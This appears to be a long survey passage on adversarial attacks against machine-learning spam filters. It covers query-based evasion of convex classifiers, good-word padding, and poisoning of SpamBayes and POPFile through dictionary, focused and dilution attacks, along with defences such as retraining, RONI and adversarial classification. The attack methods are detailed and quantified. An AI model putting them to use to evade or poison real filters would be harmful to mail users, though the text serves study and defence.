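Suppose a filter with two continuous features blocks a message only when 2x₁ + x₂ > 16 and x₁ + 2x₂ > 20. Its blocked region is convex, but its allowed region isn't, because (3, 10) and (10, 5) both pass while their midpoint, (6.5, 7.5), is blocked.

The attacker wants to send (10, 10), which the filter blocks, and each unit of change costs 1. The attacker knows that (2, 2) passes, at a cost of 16, and that nothing costing 1 or less passes. The minimal adversarial cost is therefore between 1 and 16.

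The messages that cost at most C form a diamond around (10, 10). At each of its four corners, one feature has changed by C and the other is unchanged. The blocked region is convex, so if the filter blocks all four corners, it blocks the whole diamond, and every message that passes costs more than C. If a corner passes, the attacker has found a message that costs C. The attacker therefore needs at most four queries to learn whether the minimum cost is more than C.

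The attacker then tries a new C between the two bounds. Nelson and colleagues take the square root of the bounds' product, because they measure accuracy as a ratio:

| Cost tried | Messages tested | Verdict | Minimum is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (6, 10), (14, 10), (10, 14), (10, 6) | all blocked | 4 and 16 |
| 8 | (2, 10) | passed | 4 and 8 |
| 5.66 | (4.34, 10), (15.66, 10), (10, 15.66), (10, 4.34) | only the last passed | 4 and 5.66 |
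| 4.76 | (10, 5.24) | blocked | 4.76 and 5.66 |
| 5.19 | (10, 4.81) | passed | 4.76 and 5.19 |

At a cost of 8, the attacker stops after one query because one corner that passes the filter is enough. At 5.66, three directions fail. By convexity, they would also fail at any lower cost, so the attacker drops them and from then on lowers only the second feature.

After 11 queries, the attacker has a message with a cost of 5.19 and knows that this is at most 9% above the minimum. (The true minimum is 5.) The attacker still doesn't know the slope of either rule or where most of the boundary runs. Rademacher and Goyal, cited by Nelson and colleagues, proved that the number of queries needed to map the whole boundary of a convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features. The diamond has only two corners per feature, so with 1,000 features a round takes at most 2,000 queries.

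### How the number of queries grows

The number of rounds, L, depends on the starting bounds C⁺ and C⁻ and on the accuracy ε the attacker wants:

L = log₂ ( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up

In the example, C⁻/C⁺ is 16, and the attacker needs five rounds to get within 10% of the minimum. Even if the upper bound is a million times the lower one, the attacker can get within 1% in 11 rounds.

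With D features, the search takes at most 2DL queries, but it can waste many of them by testing every direction in every round. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues pointed out that searching one direction at a time can be just as wasteful on regions of the opposite shape. Their improved version takes about √L steps along one direction, then checks the others at the cost it has reached. Each round either narrows the bounds a lot or eliminates a direction, so the search takes on the order of L + √L·D queries. For 1,000 features and 11 rounds, the guaranteed maximum falls from 22,000 queries to about 16,000. No method can do better than the larger of D and L in the worst case, which limits further improvement.

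The search fails if the allowed region is convex but the blocked region is not. Suppose an anomaly detector allows only messages within a distance of 1 from (7, 7), and the attacker again wants to send (10, 10). Changing one feature never gets the message through, but changing both to (7.7, 7.7) does, with a total change of 4.6. The diamond around (10, 10) touches the allowed region along an edge, and none of its corners reach the region.

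For this case, Nelson and colleagues adapted a randomized method. The attacker starts from a legitimate message and moves at random through the allowed region, querying the filter to stay inside it. If none of the points visited is close enough to the spam the attacker wants to send, the attacker makes a flat cut through their average and discards the side that can't contain a closer message. Each cut very probably removes at least a third of the remaining volume. The attacker repeats this until they find a message within the desired distance or can be nearly certain that none exists.

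This takes on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is polynomial, so it counts as efficient in theory, but for 1,000 features it comes to 10¹⁵ queries. Sending them at the 2010 forum prices would cost at least $100 billion.

### How the attacker measures cost

So far, the cost of a message has been the sum of its changes. Nelson and colleagues also consider a family of measures with a parameter p:

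cost = (c₁|x₁ − xᵃ₁|ᵖ + … + c_D|x_D − xᵃ_D|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᵃ is the message the attacker wants to send, and each c sets how much a change to one feature counts. If every c is 1, p = 1 gives the sum of the changes. With p = 2, the result is the straight-line distance, so changes of 3 and 4 give 5 instead of 7. As p grows without limit, only the largest change counts.

| Cost measure | Blocked region convex | Allowed region convex |
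|---|---|---|
| p below 1 | order of L + √L·D | no efficient general method known |
| p = 1 (sum) | order of L + √L·D | order of D⁵ |
| p = 2 (distance) | exponential in D for any fixed accuracy | polynomial in D |
| p infinite (largest change) | exponential in D for anything under twice the minimum | polynomial in D |

A convex blocked region is hard to search when cost is measured as Euclidean distance, because the messages within a given cost form a ball. If the filter blocks all the corners of a diamond, each at cost C along a feature axis, it must also block everything inside. But the largest ball that fits inside the diamond has a radius of only C/√D, where D is the number of features. With 1,000 features, the attacker can be sure only of getting within a factor of about 32 of the minimum cost.

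Testing more directions would help, but a blocked message in one direction reveals little about directions at a wide angle to it, and a space with many features has an enormous number of those. Nelson and colleagues proved that in the worst case, getting within a factor of 1 + ε takes at least this many queries:

( (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((D − 2)/2)

The attacker would need at least 1.3 million queries to get within a factor of two if there are 100 features, and more than 10⁶² if there are 1,000.

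This gives a spam filter little protection. Nelson and colleagues consider the sum of the changes a natural measure of how much somebody has edited an email. Under that measure, a convex blocked region is easy to search.

### Copying whatever the defender can learn

Vorobeychik and Li showed that an attacker can copy any filter the defender can learn efficiently, whether convex or non-convex. The attacker runs the defender's own learning algorithm on messages labeled by the filter. This is, if anything, easier than the defender's task, because the filter itself is a classifier of the right type that fits those labels perfectly.

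This is consistent with the proof that general convex regions are hard to learn. If learning a region takes exponentially many examples, neither the attacker nor the defender can learn it efficiently.

Vorobeychik and Li tested the idea on Enron email with naive Bayes and with a support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Copying worked for both, but better for the SVM, largely because the SVM is the more effective learning algorithm and the attacker also used one. The copy may still misclassify padded spam, so the result does not settle, for practical purposes, which classifiers are easy to evade, although Vorobeychik and Li suggested it does.

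### When choosing at random helps

Suppose a filter switches at random between two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of messages, and an attacker writes a message to evade the one it uses with probability p. The message always passes when the filter uses that classifier. Vorobeychik and Li assume that it also passes the other one with probability 1 − Δ:

chance of passing = p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

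The attacker targets whichever of the two classifiers the filter uses more often, so the defender should use each half the time. The attacker's chance of passing the filter is then 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the fraction of messages on which the classifiers disagree. If they disagree on 10% of messages, the best switching rate reduces the attacker's success rate from 100% to 95%.

More accurate classifiers make this worse. Two classifiers that each misclassify 2% of messages can disagree on at most 4%, so the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li were careful not to recommend inaccurate classifiers on these grounds. The formula also takes Δ from ordinary mail, which differs from messages written to fool a classifier. That may explain why the switching spam classifier in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, which used two different sets of features, did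 much better than the formula implies.

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tampers with a broad range of messages and can't tailor each one. In Vorobeychik and Li's simplest model, such an attack succeeds on a fixed share of messages, and the classifier's accuracy matters only for the rest. The defender should therefore nearly always use the more accurate of two classifiers. The exception is when that classifier is noticeably easier to attack, because switching evenly between the two can lead the attacker to target the less accurate one. Vorobeychik and Li thought this exception would seldom matter in practice.

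These models let the attacker target only one classifier at a time. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, let the attacker randomize too. They treat the contest as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and compute the attacker's best mix of changes. Their procedure repeatedly finds the best change against a weighted set of classifiers, then gives more weight to the classifiers that the change failed to fool. It was effective against linear image classifiers and deep neural networks that classify images. A spammer who sees only verdicts couldn't run it directly, but could run it on copies of the classifiers.

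### Combining linear filters that look for words

The filter in the two-feature example combines two linear filters and blocks a message only if both do. It was easy to evade because its features were continuous. *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (Stevens and Lowd, 2013) studies combinations of linear filters. When the features are words that are either present or absent, a simple construction shows how hard such a filter can be to evade.

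A linear filter can allow exactly one message. It gives each word in that message a weight of −1 and every other word +1, so that message has the lowest score, and the filter's threshold is just above that score. Two such filters for different messages can be combined so that a message passes if either filter allows it. The combined filter lets through exactly two messages, and filters of this combined kind are not ACRE learnable.

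Suppose the filter uses 30 words and passes only two messages. One, which the attacker already knows, differs from the spam in all 30 words, and the other differs in only 10. The filter blocks every other message, so failed tests give no hint of where to look. There are about 30 million ways to choose 10 words from 30, and until the attacker finds the right combination, their best message needs 30 changes, three times the minimum. With 100 words and 25 changes, there are about 2.4 × 10²³ combinations.

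This filter is hard to evade only because it blocks almost everything, including practically all legitimate mail, so no mail provider could use it. A usable filter has to let through a huge variety of messages, and an attacker can start from any of them.

### What worst-case hardness leaves unprotected

A worst-case lower bound on queries means that no method can guarantee finding a near-minimal change that evades the filter, for every filter in a family, with fewer queries. A particular filter may still be easy to evade. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues argue in *Classifier Evasion* that such lower bounds would be significant evidence of security. They would be if they held for the filter in use and the attacker needed a near-minimal change. A spammer who can add 50 words instead of 10 doesn't need the change to be near-minimal.

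The bounds also count only queries. An attacker with mail similar to the training data can train a substitute filter and study it without querying the real one. Nelson and colleagues list as an open problem how much an attacker can learn about the real filter this way. An attacker would also learn more from a filter that returned its scores instead of just its verdicts. If the filter were linear with 1,000 features, 1,001 queries would be enough to work out all its weights.

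Most of their other open problems concern filters and attackers that don't fit the theory. They knew of only one result outside the convex family, Lowd and Meek's guarantee for linear filters with yes-or-no features. They didn't know whether an attacker could efficiently find evasions of SVMs with curved boundaries that change the message almost as little as possible, or whether randomized filters provably require more queries. If the allowed region consists of several separate pieces, they thought a general guarantee was probably impossible, because a small piece could lie very close to the attacker's message without any query revealing it.

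The attacker also has to turn points back into emails. Some combinations of feature values match no email. The search in the example ended at (10, 4.81), but if the features are word counts, no email contains a word 4.81 times. Other points match many emails, because different emails can have the same word counts.

Their final problem concerns a filter that retrains on the attacker's queries. Labelling every query as spam might stop the evasion, but many of the queries resemble legitimate mail, so the filter could learn to block legitimate mail too.

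## Retraining on attacked messages and the poisoning this allows

A good word helps spam get past a filter only because spam rarely contains it. If a spammer puts "meeting" into a large mailing and the provider trains the filter on some of those messages, the word becomes more common in the filter's spam examples and its weight rises. Retraining like this was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. But it also lets spammers write part of the filter's training data, and several researchers have worked out how an attacker could abuse that.

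### How a good word wears out

In the eight-word example filter, "meeting" divides the odds of spam by 20. Suppose it appeared in 200 of 1,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 1,000 spams. Spammers then start adding it, and it appears in 100 of the next 1,000 spams. After the filter is retrained on those spams, "meeting" only halves the odds. The message "refinance cheap click meeting attached", which used to pass with odds of 4, now has odds of 40. If "meeting" appears in 400 of the 1,000 spams instead, it doubles the odds and becomes a bad word.

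A maxent filter can also recover because training on a padded spam that scored too low raises the weights of pitch words such as "refinance" and "cheap", along with that of the padding word "meeting". The spammer can change the padding from one mailing to the next but has to keep most of the pitch.

Both effects depend on volume. A word that one spammer uses in one small mailing barely changes the counts and stays good.

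### Lowd and Meek's retraining test

Lowd and Meek tested retraining on their Hotmail filters by randomly splitting their 10,000 test messages into 5,000 for retraining and 5,000 for retesting. To attack a spam message, they took a list of 1,000 good words that First-N or Best-N had found by querying the filter, and added words from it at random, one at a time, until the message passed. If 100 words were not enough, they sent the original. Stopping as soon as a message passed gave the filter as little as possible to learn from, and the long list made the attacks vary.

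They then added the 5,000 retraining messages, with the spam padded and the legitimate mail unchanged, to the original 500,000. A single copy of the new messages would have made up only 1% of the data, so the researchers tried between one and 100 copies and kept the number that worked best on padded and unpadded test mail combined.

The table gives the loss in blocked spam, compared with the original filter on unpadded spam. A negative loss means the retrained filter blocked slightly more.

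| Filter | Word list | Loss before retraining | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | First-N | 62.52% | −0.02% |
| Naive Bayes | Best-N | 87.22% | −1.38% |
| Maxent | First-N | 99.76% | −0.30% |
| Maxent | Best-N | 99.94% | 0.15% |

Retraining made the Best-N words almost useless against the maxent filter, though they had previously got nearly all spam past it. The retrained filters also blocked slightly more unpadded spam than the originals, perhaps because the new training messages came from the same eight days as the retest messages. The attacks had weakened maxent much more than naive Bayes, and Lowd and Meek concluded that maxent depends more on frequent retraining.

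The result is less reassuring than it looks in the table, because the attacker in the test never searches for new words. The retraining and retest messages were padded from the same 1,000 words, so the filter had already seen the whole list. A real spammer could run First-N on the retrained filter and find new words with a few thousand queries. These might be weaker than the first list, since the best words would already have been used, but nobody measured that. Lowd and Meek said only that they "assume (and hope!)" that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

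The test favored the filter in two other ways. All the spam in the retraining set had been through the attack, whereas a real provider would get a mixture of attacked and unmodified spam. The researchers also chose the number of copies by looking at test results, which tends to make the filter look better than it is. They called the experiments preliminary and described them as one plausible scenario.

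The padding in the retraining messages also mattered. When Wittel and Wu had trained SpamBayes on their advertisement without padding, the filter became only slightly better at catching the advertisement padded with common words.

### Spam padded with real mail

A spammer can pad a message without a word list by copying passages from legitimate mail, which contain plenty of good words in a natural order. Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006) tested this in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, using about half a million spams and a similar number of legitimate messages pooled from many sources.

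*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) gives the fullest description of the experiment by Webb and his co-authors. They used four filters: naive Bayes, a support vector machine, LogitBoost (which adds up many simple rules) and the program SpamProbe. Each was up to 98% accurate on ordinary mail. They made "camouflaged" messages by combining spam with parts of legitimate messages. Some had twice as much spam text as legitimate text, and others the reverse. Accuracy on the camouflaged messages fell to between 50% and 75%.

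Webb and colleagues then trained the filters on a collection that was half normal mail and half camouflaged messages, with every camouflaged message labelled as spam. This improved accuracy on camouflaged mail. Jorgensen and colleagues also found in their own tests that retraining on attacked messages can help, but added that the filter can learn the attackers' pattern only if the attackers keep to one. Webb's later dissertation, *Automatic identification and removal of low quality online information*, described the two sides as stuck in an arms race and looked for ways out that involve redesigning the filter.

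Retraining has a drawback when a camouflaged message is labelled as spam, because the filter then counts every word in it as evidence of spam, including whole paragraphs that somebody wrote to a friend or colleague.

### When the padding damages the filter

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) measured that damage in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*. The spammers they imagine add common English words to all their spam so that people's filters will learn to associate those words with spam and start blocking legitimate mail. These spammers don't care whether the padded messages themselves get through.

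The researchers used the linguistics mailing-list collection on which Androutsopoulos and colleagues had tested their filter, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. They padded each spam, in both the training and test sets, with words drawn at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words, adding two to the subject line and 100 to the body. Of the listed words, 982 occurred in the collection, and they made up 43% of its text, so nearly any legitimate message would contain some.

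Stern and his co-authors reported precision, the share of blocked messages that really are spam. It fell from 84.7% to 67.1% for a naive Bayes filter that used all words, and from 94.5% to 84.5% for one that used only the most informative words. Converted into approximate counts, the results are:

| Filter | Legitimate messages blocked, no padding | Legitimate messages blocked, padding | Spams missed, no padding | Spams missed, padding |
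|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 87 | 235 | 2 | 0 |
| Informative words only | 28 | 88 | 2 | 0 |

The number of blocked legitimate messages roughly tripled. That would ruin either filter for most users, because losing a legitimate message is much worse than receiving an extra advertisement. But the filters also caught every spam message, so the padding hurt the spammers who used it.

This seems to clash with Lowd and Meek's result, in which retraining on padded spam did no visible harm. The results may differ partly because the teams reported harm differently. Lowd and Meek compared their filters at a fixed false positive rate of 10%. If they reset the threshold after retraining to keep that rate, any damage would have appeared as missed spam, and very little did. They also had 500,000 unaffected messages to dilute the padding, while every spam used to train Stern's filter contained 102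 extra words.

Stern and colleagues doubted that spammers would ever carry out this attack, and compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. The attack needs all the biggest senders to pad their spam, but any one of them could make its own mail more likely to arrive than its competitors' by dropping the padding and avoiding the words the others had turned bad. The attack would also work slowly on filters that had already learned from years of clean mail, though a new filter would be more exposed.

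As a defence, they suggested weighting each word by its "trustworthiness", the probability that a stranger could guess whether it belongs to the user's vocabulary. The filter would move the scores of easily guessed words towards neutral and leave the scores of friends' names and work terms unchanged. Ignoring all common words would be easier, but it could leave some messages with no usable text.

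### Hundreds of thousands of one-word messages

Poisoning can also do the opposite and make a filter let more spam through. In 2006, Graham-Cumming found a way to do this by diluting the bad words, without using any good words.

Extra training spams that don't contain a bad word reduce the share of spam in which that word occurs. In the example filter, "refinance" had a ratio of 20 because it occurred in 200 of the 1,000 training spams. After 9,000 more spams, each containing one meaningless word, it occurs in only 2% of spam and its ratio is 2. The ratios of "cheap" and "click" also fall to a tenth, to 0.5 and 0.4. The filter may raise its prior odds tenfold because spam is now ten times as common, but the prior odds count only once per message, while the ratio of every bad word is cut. The odds for "refinance cheap click" fall from 400 to 10 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4, and the message passes.

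Graham-Cumming tested this with a naive Bayes filter that retrained on every message, using its own classifications as labels. He gave it 10,075 messages from his own mail, 3,417 of them spam, and mixed in messages whose body was a single random eight-letter string. Each added message had the header of a real spam so that the filter would always block it and then learn from it.

The filter caught 99.80% of the spam with no extra messages, and just under 97% when the attacker sent 100 one-word messages for every real spam. The attack used 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of the 3,417 spams delivered, or nearly 3,400 for each one. At the 2010 forum prices for spam, each delivered message cost between 34 cents and $1.70, hundreds of times the normal cost. The filter also let through a legitimate message that it had been blocking by mistake.

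A filter can easily stop the attack by deleting words it has rarely encountered or by not training on its own classifications. However, Graham-Cumming pointed out that some filters divide by the total number of words instead of the number of messages. A spammer could poison those filters with far fewer messages by putting many random words in each one. He concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

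### Poisoning through the user's corrections

A filter that learns only from its user's corrections is safe from the one-word messages, because it blocks them and the user has nothing to correct. But an attacker can provoke a correction by getting spam delivered. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) did this to POPFile in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*. POPFile counted every repetition of a word as separate evidence, so a slightly good word repeated 1,000 times outweighed everything else in a spam message and got it delivered.

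The user would then see the spam in the inbox and reclassify it, as POPFile users were encouraged to do, which added 1,000 to the word's count in spam. The researchers sent three such messages that repeated "thanks", "next" and "end", and corrected the filter each time. POPFile had previously rated a friendly note thanking somebody for an email and promising to look at it next week as almost certainly legitimate. After the three corrections, it gave the same note a spam probability of 0.9998.

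They had picked the three words to match that note, so the example shows what is possible, not how often it would happen by chance. The flaw was also specific to POPFile, which counted every repetition of a word, while SpamBayes and DSPAM counted a word once per message. The researchers proposed that POPFile cap the number of repetitions. The trap is more general, though, since the spammer gains if the message passes and again if the user then reports it to the filter.

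### A whole dictionary in one message

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues carried out the most thorough of these attacks, on SpamBayes, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They imagined an organisation that filters everyone's mail with one copy of SpamBayes and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail it receives.

Their attacker can get some messages into the training data but controls only the body of each message, not the headers, and the organisation always labels the attack messages as spam. These labels are correct, and a careful person checking the messages by hand would also call them spam.

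SpamBayes first computes a raw score for each word:

raw score = share of spams with the word / (share of spams with the word + share of legitimate messages with the word)

It then pulls the scores of rare words towards a prior guess x, which counts as much as s messages. If n training messages contain the word, then

word score = (s × x + n × raw score) / (s + n)

To judge a message, the program selects up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, ignoring any with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It then uses a statistical test to combine the scores into one number between 0 and 1. The message counts as legitimate if that number is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" if it is in between.

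With this method, adding a word to an attack message raises that word's score without affecting any other word's, and raising a word's score never lowers the overall score of a message containing it. An attacker who wants legitimate mail blocked therefore loses nothing by adding another word. The ideal attack message contains every word that the victim's correspondents might use, which an attacker can approximate in practice with a dictionary.

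The damage falls mainly on rarer words. Suppose the training data holds 5,000 spams and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "meeting" occurs in 1,000 of the legitimate messages and 50 of the spams. Its raw score is 0.05. After 101 attack messages containing the whole dictionary, its score rises to 0.13, and "meeting" is still a good word. But the same attack raises the raw score of "audit", which occurs in 20 legitimate messages and no spam, from 0 to 0.83. Most people's mail contains many such words, though each is uncommon.

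Nelson and colleagues tried three versions of the attack on 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's mail. The first used the 98,568 words of a spelling dictionary, the second used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, including slang and common misspellings, and the third simulated the ideal attack, which uses every possible word. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training data, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The spelling dictionary did less harm, and the ideal attack soon made the filter classify all legitimate mail as spam. The researchers judged that at 1% most users would be better off without the filter, which is the result a spammer would want.

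Random dictionary words failed as a good-word attack because they made spam look more like spam. That doesn't matter in a poisoning attack, where the attacker doesn't mind if the filter blocks the message, as long as it then trains on it. Sending the whole dictionary also undermines the idea of trustworthy words, which assumes that a stranger can't guess which uncommon words a person uses. A spammer who sends all of them doesn't have to guess. Only names and other strings outside the attacker's list stay safe.

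The attack is larger than the 1% figure suggests. Nelson and his co-authors acknowledged that their attack messages were enormous. With 204 attack messages, or 2% of the total, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, which is about 86% of the words in the training data. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wondered how big the messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of words that the filter learns from any one message. That would force the attacker to spread the dictionary over many more messages.

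### Blocking one expected message

The dictionary attack is easy to notice because half of a company's mail lands in the wrong folder. In the focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block only one message. Nelson and colleagues gave the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words that are likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the rival, its products and its employees. When the customer's filter trains on this spam, it learns to associate those words with spam and sends the bid to the spam folder.

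The researchers tested the attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, targeting one at a time. They added 300 attack messages to SpamBayes's 5,000 clean training messages, an increase of 6%, and varied how many of the target's words the attacker guessed correctly. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter's verdict changed to "unsure" or spam for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With only 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because the sample of targets was small.

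Partial knowledge helps the attacker a lot because the scores of the guessed words rose sharply. The scores of the missed words fell because the total number of spams had grown, but they fell too little to offset the rise.

Both attacks make the filter block too much. A year later, *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added a third SpamBayes attack that let spam into the inbox.

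### Two defences and where they failed

One way to protect a filter is to test each message before learning from it. Nelson and his co-authors called their version Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). The program picks 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from mail it already has. It trains one small filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new message, then compares how well they classify the 50. It does this five times, averages the results, and rejects the new message if adding it makes classification too much worse.

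Training on a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the small filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. None of 120 ordinary spams reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between the two figures caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary, and the margin may be fragile, because ordinary spam already did a fair amount of harm and an attacker who put a tenth of the dictionary in each message might well stay below the cutoff.

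RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused message damages the score of one future email, which can't be among the 50 test messages because it hasn't arrived yet.

The second defence leaves the poisoned messages in the training data and moves the thresholds. If the attack raises the scores of all mail, spam may still score higher than legitimate mail, and new thresholds could separate them. The program trains on half of its data and scores the other half. For each possible threshold, it takes the spam that scored below it and the legitimate mail that scored above it, and computes what fraction of these messages are spam. It sets the lower and upper thresholds where this fraction is 5% and 95%, or 10% and 90%.

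This defense protected legitimate mail from the dictionary attack. SpamBayes no longer classified any of it as spam and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the data, so someone would have had to sort that mail by hand. The scores of spam and legitimate mail had moved closer together, and no choice of thresholds could separate them completely.

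### How fast to learn and whom to trust

A provider that relies on retraining wants to do it quickly, because padding spam with good words works until the provider has collected and labelled enough padded messages. Sharma and Lewis, in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, noted the same problem with disguised spellings. A filter that has to learn each new spelling from spam it has seen is always some way behind.

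To learn faster, a filter must give more weight to recent mail, which gives the senders of that mail more influence over the filter. Suppose an attacker has written 100 of the 5,000 new messages in an experiment like Lowd and Meek's. If each new message is added once to the 500,000 older ones, the attacker's messages make up 0.02% of the training data. If the provider adds 100 copies of each new message instead, half of the data is recent and the attacker's share is 1%, the level at which SpamBayes became useless. The comparison is loose, since the filters differ and the SpamBayes attack messages were huge, but the duplication that made retraining work so well in the Hotmail test would clearly make poisoning easier too, by up to 50 times.

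RONI screens new messages before the filter trains on them, but a strict screen would also discard some of the messages that the filter most needs to learn from. These are spams padded with good words, which differ from dictionary attack messages mainly in length. None of these studies tested screening and retraining together.

Cloudmark's *A Reputation-Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, the company's own account of its product, describes a service that trusts each user's reports according to how often other recipients agree with them. Checking who supplied the labels in this way should make it hard for a spammer to pass off spam as legitimate by voting for it. It does nothing against a dictionary attack, because everyone who reports the message as spam is correct.

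A large provider's shared filter is the hardest to poison, even though it is the one where finding good words helps an attacker most. At one point, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to each label one message they had received. If Hotmail chose those messages at random, an attacker who wanted to write 1% of the labelled mail would have to send about 1% of all the mail its users received. A small company that trains its filter on every message is much easier to poison, because 100 messages a week might be enough.

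There is little sign that spammers tried to poison filters. Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 paper on common words, said in April 2008 that he had not seen them use such attacks in the four years since. He still thought it might be worth adding RONI to SpamBayes. The prisoner's dilemma could explain the lack of interest, since a spammer who spoils other people's filters does all the work but shares the benefit with every competitor. That reasoning doesn't apply to the contractor who wants to block a rival's bid, because he needs no cooperation. His attack would also barely show up in a count of ordinary spam. RONI failed against that attack, and Nelson and his co-authors tested the movable thresholds only against the dictionary attack.

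## Filters built to resist added words

Retraining gives a filter new weights, but the filter still adds up evidence from words, so a spammer can keep looking for more good words. Other defences change how the filter classifies a message. Some work out how a spammer would have disguised the message, some score parts of it separately, and some never count good words in its favour. In tests, several of these filters caught padded spam that ordinary filters missed. However, most of them did worse on ordinary mail, and spammers could still evade each one in another way.

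### Working out the spammer's cheapest disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter's designer and a spammer. The designer gains 1 for every message the filter classifies correctly and loses 1 for every spam it lets through. Blocking a legitimate message costs 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment. These numbers determine the best threshold:

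threshold odds = (gain from passing legitimate mail + cost of blocking it) / (gain from blocking spam + cost of passing it)

With a cost of 10, this is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), so the filter should block a message when its odds of being spam exceed 5.5.

The spammer gains 20 for each spam delivered, minus a penalty for every change made to it, because a heavily altered advertisement no longer sells anything. The spammer therefore disguises a message only if the total penalty is less than the gain.

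The spammer's best move is the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold. The cost of those changes is the minimal adversarial cost from Lowd and Meek's later theory, except that here the spammer knows all the weights and needs no queries. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, but Dalvi and his co-authors closely approximated it by rounding the scores to whole numbers. Their program finds the lowest-cost way to close each possible gap using only the first word, then the first two, and so on. If every added word has the same cost, the spammer adds the strongest good words first.

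The new filter runs this calculation backwards. For each incoming message, it finds all the spams that a spammer would have turned into exactly that message, and adds up their probabilities:

P(message | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(original | spam) over all originals that the spammer would turn into this message

The message itself counts as one of the originals if the spammer would have sent it unchanged, either because it already passes the filter or because disguising it wouldn't be worthwhile. The probability of the message in legitimate mail stays the same because legitimate senders don't disguise their messages.

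In the eight-word example filter, "refinance cheap click" has odds of 400, and adding "meeting" and "attached" lowers them to 4, below the threshold of 9. Suppose that 1% of spams naturally contain "meeting", that 4% contain "attached", and that a spammer can add up to two words. Without padding, only one in 2,500 spams with this pitch would contain both words. But a spammer who knows the weights adds whichever of the two is missing, so all of them do. The padded message is then 2,500 times as common in spam as the filter estimated from its training data, which raises its odds from 4 to 10,000 and makes the padding evidence of spam.

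Checking every original would take too long for a message with many good words. Dalvi and colleagues proved that the easiest disguise of a spam message is also the easiest disguise of any partly disguised version of it. The program can therefore count only the versions made by removing a single word, which gives a lower bound on the sum. In the example, versions that lack only "meeting" are 99 times as common as the version with both words, and versions that lack only "attached" are 24 times as common. That multiplies the odds by 1 + 99 + 24, or 124, which is more than enough to block the message.

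### How well the game worked

The researchers tried the filter on the linguistics mailing-list collection that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used. They simulated three spammers, who could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet. The table gives the results for two of the three penalties:

| Filter and attack | Spams missed, of 481 (penalty 10) | Legitimate messages blocked, of 2,412 (penalty 10) | Spams missed (penalty 1,000) | Legitimate messages blocked (penalty 1,000) |
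|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 94 | 2 | 165 | 1 |
| Naive Bayes, added words | 481 | 2 | 481 | 1 |
| New filter, added words | 93 | 0 | 164 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes, added characters | 477 | 2 | 477 | 1 |
| New filter, added characters | 94 | 0 | 165 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 | 2 | 414 | 1 |
| New filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 | 229 | 0 |

Adding up to 20 words to each message got all the spam past naive Bayes. The new filter caught about as much of this padded spam as naive Bayes had caught of unaltered spam. It was less effective when spammers replaced words with synonyms, but it still missed far fewer of those messages than naive Bayes did.

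The new filter blocked almost no legitimate mail because its formula is based on the assumption that spammers will disguise any message that would otherwise be blocked, if disguising it is worthwhile. When such a message arrives undisguised, the filter gives it zero probability of being spam. A spammer who added no good words at all would therefore get "refinance cheap click" through. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that real adversaries often act suboptimally, but they reported no results for the new filter on undisguised spam.

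A spammer can also defeat the new filter by adding one more word than necessary. The message "cheap click" has spam odds of 20, and the smallest change that disguises it is adding "meeting", which lowers the odds to 1. The new filter is designed to catch this change, so it raises the odds to 100. But if the spammer adds "attached" as well, the message would still pass with either word removed, so it no longer counts as the smallest disguise. The filter leaves its odds at 0.2 and lets it through.

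Both failures occur because the simulated spammer plans only against the old filter. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, criticise the approach for assuming that the adversary doesn't respond optimally to the improved classifier. Dalvi and his co-authors had listed the spammer's best response as future work.

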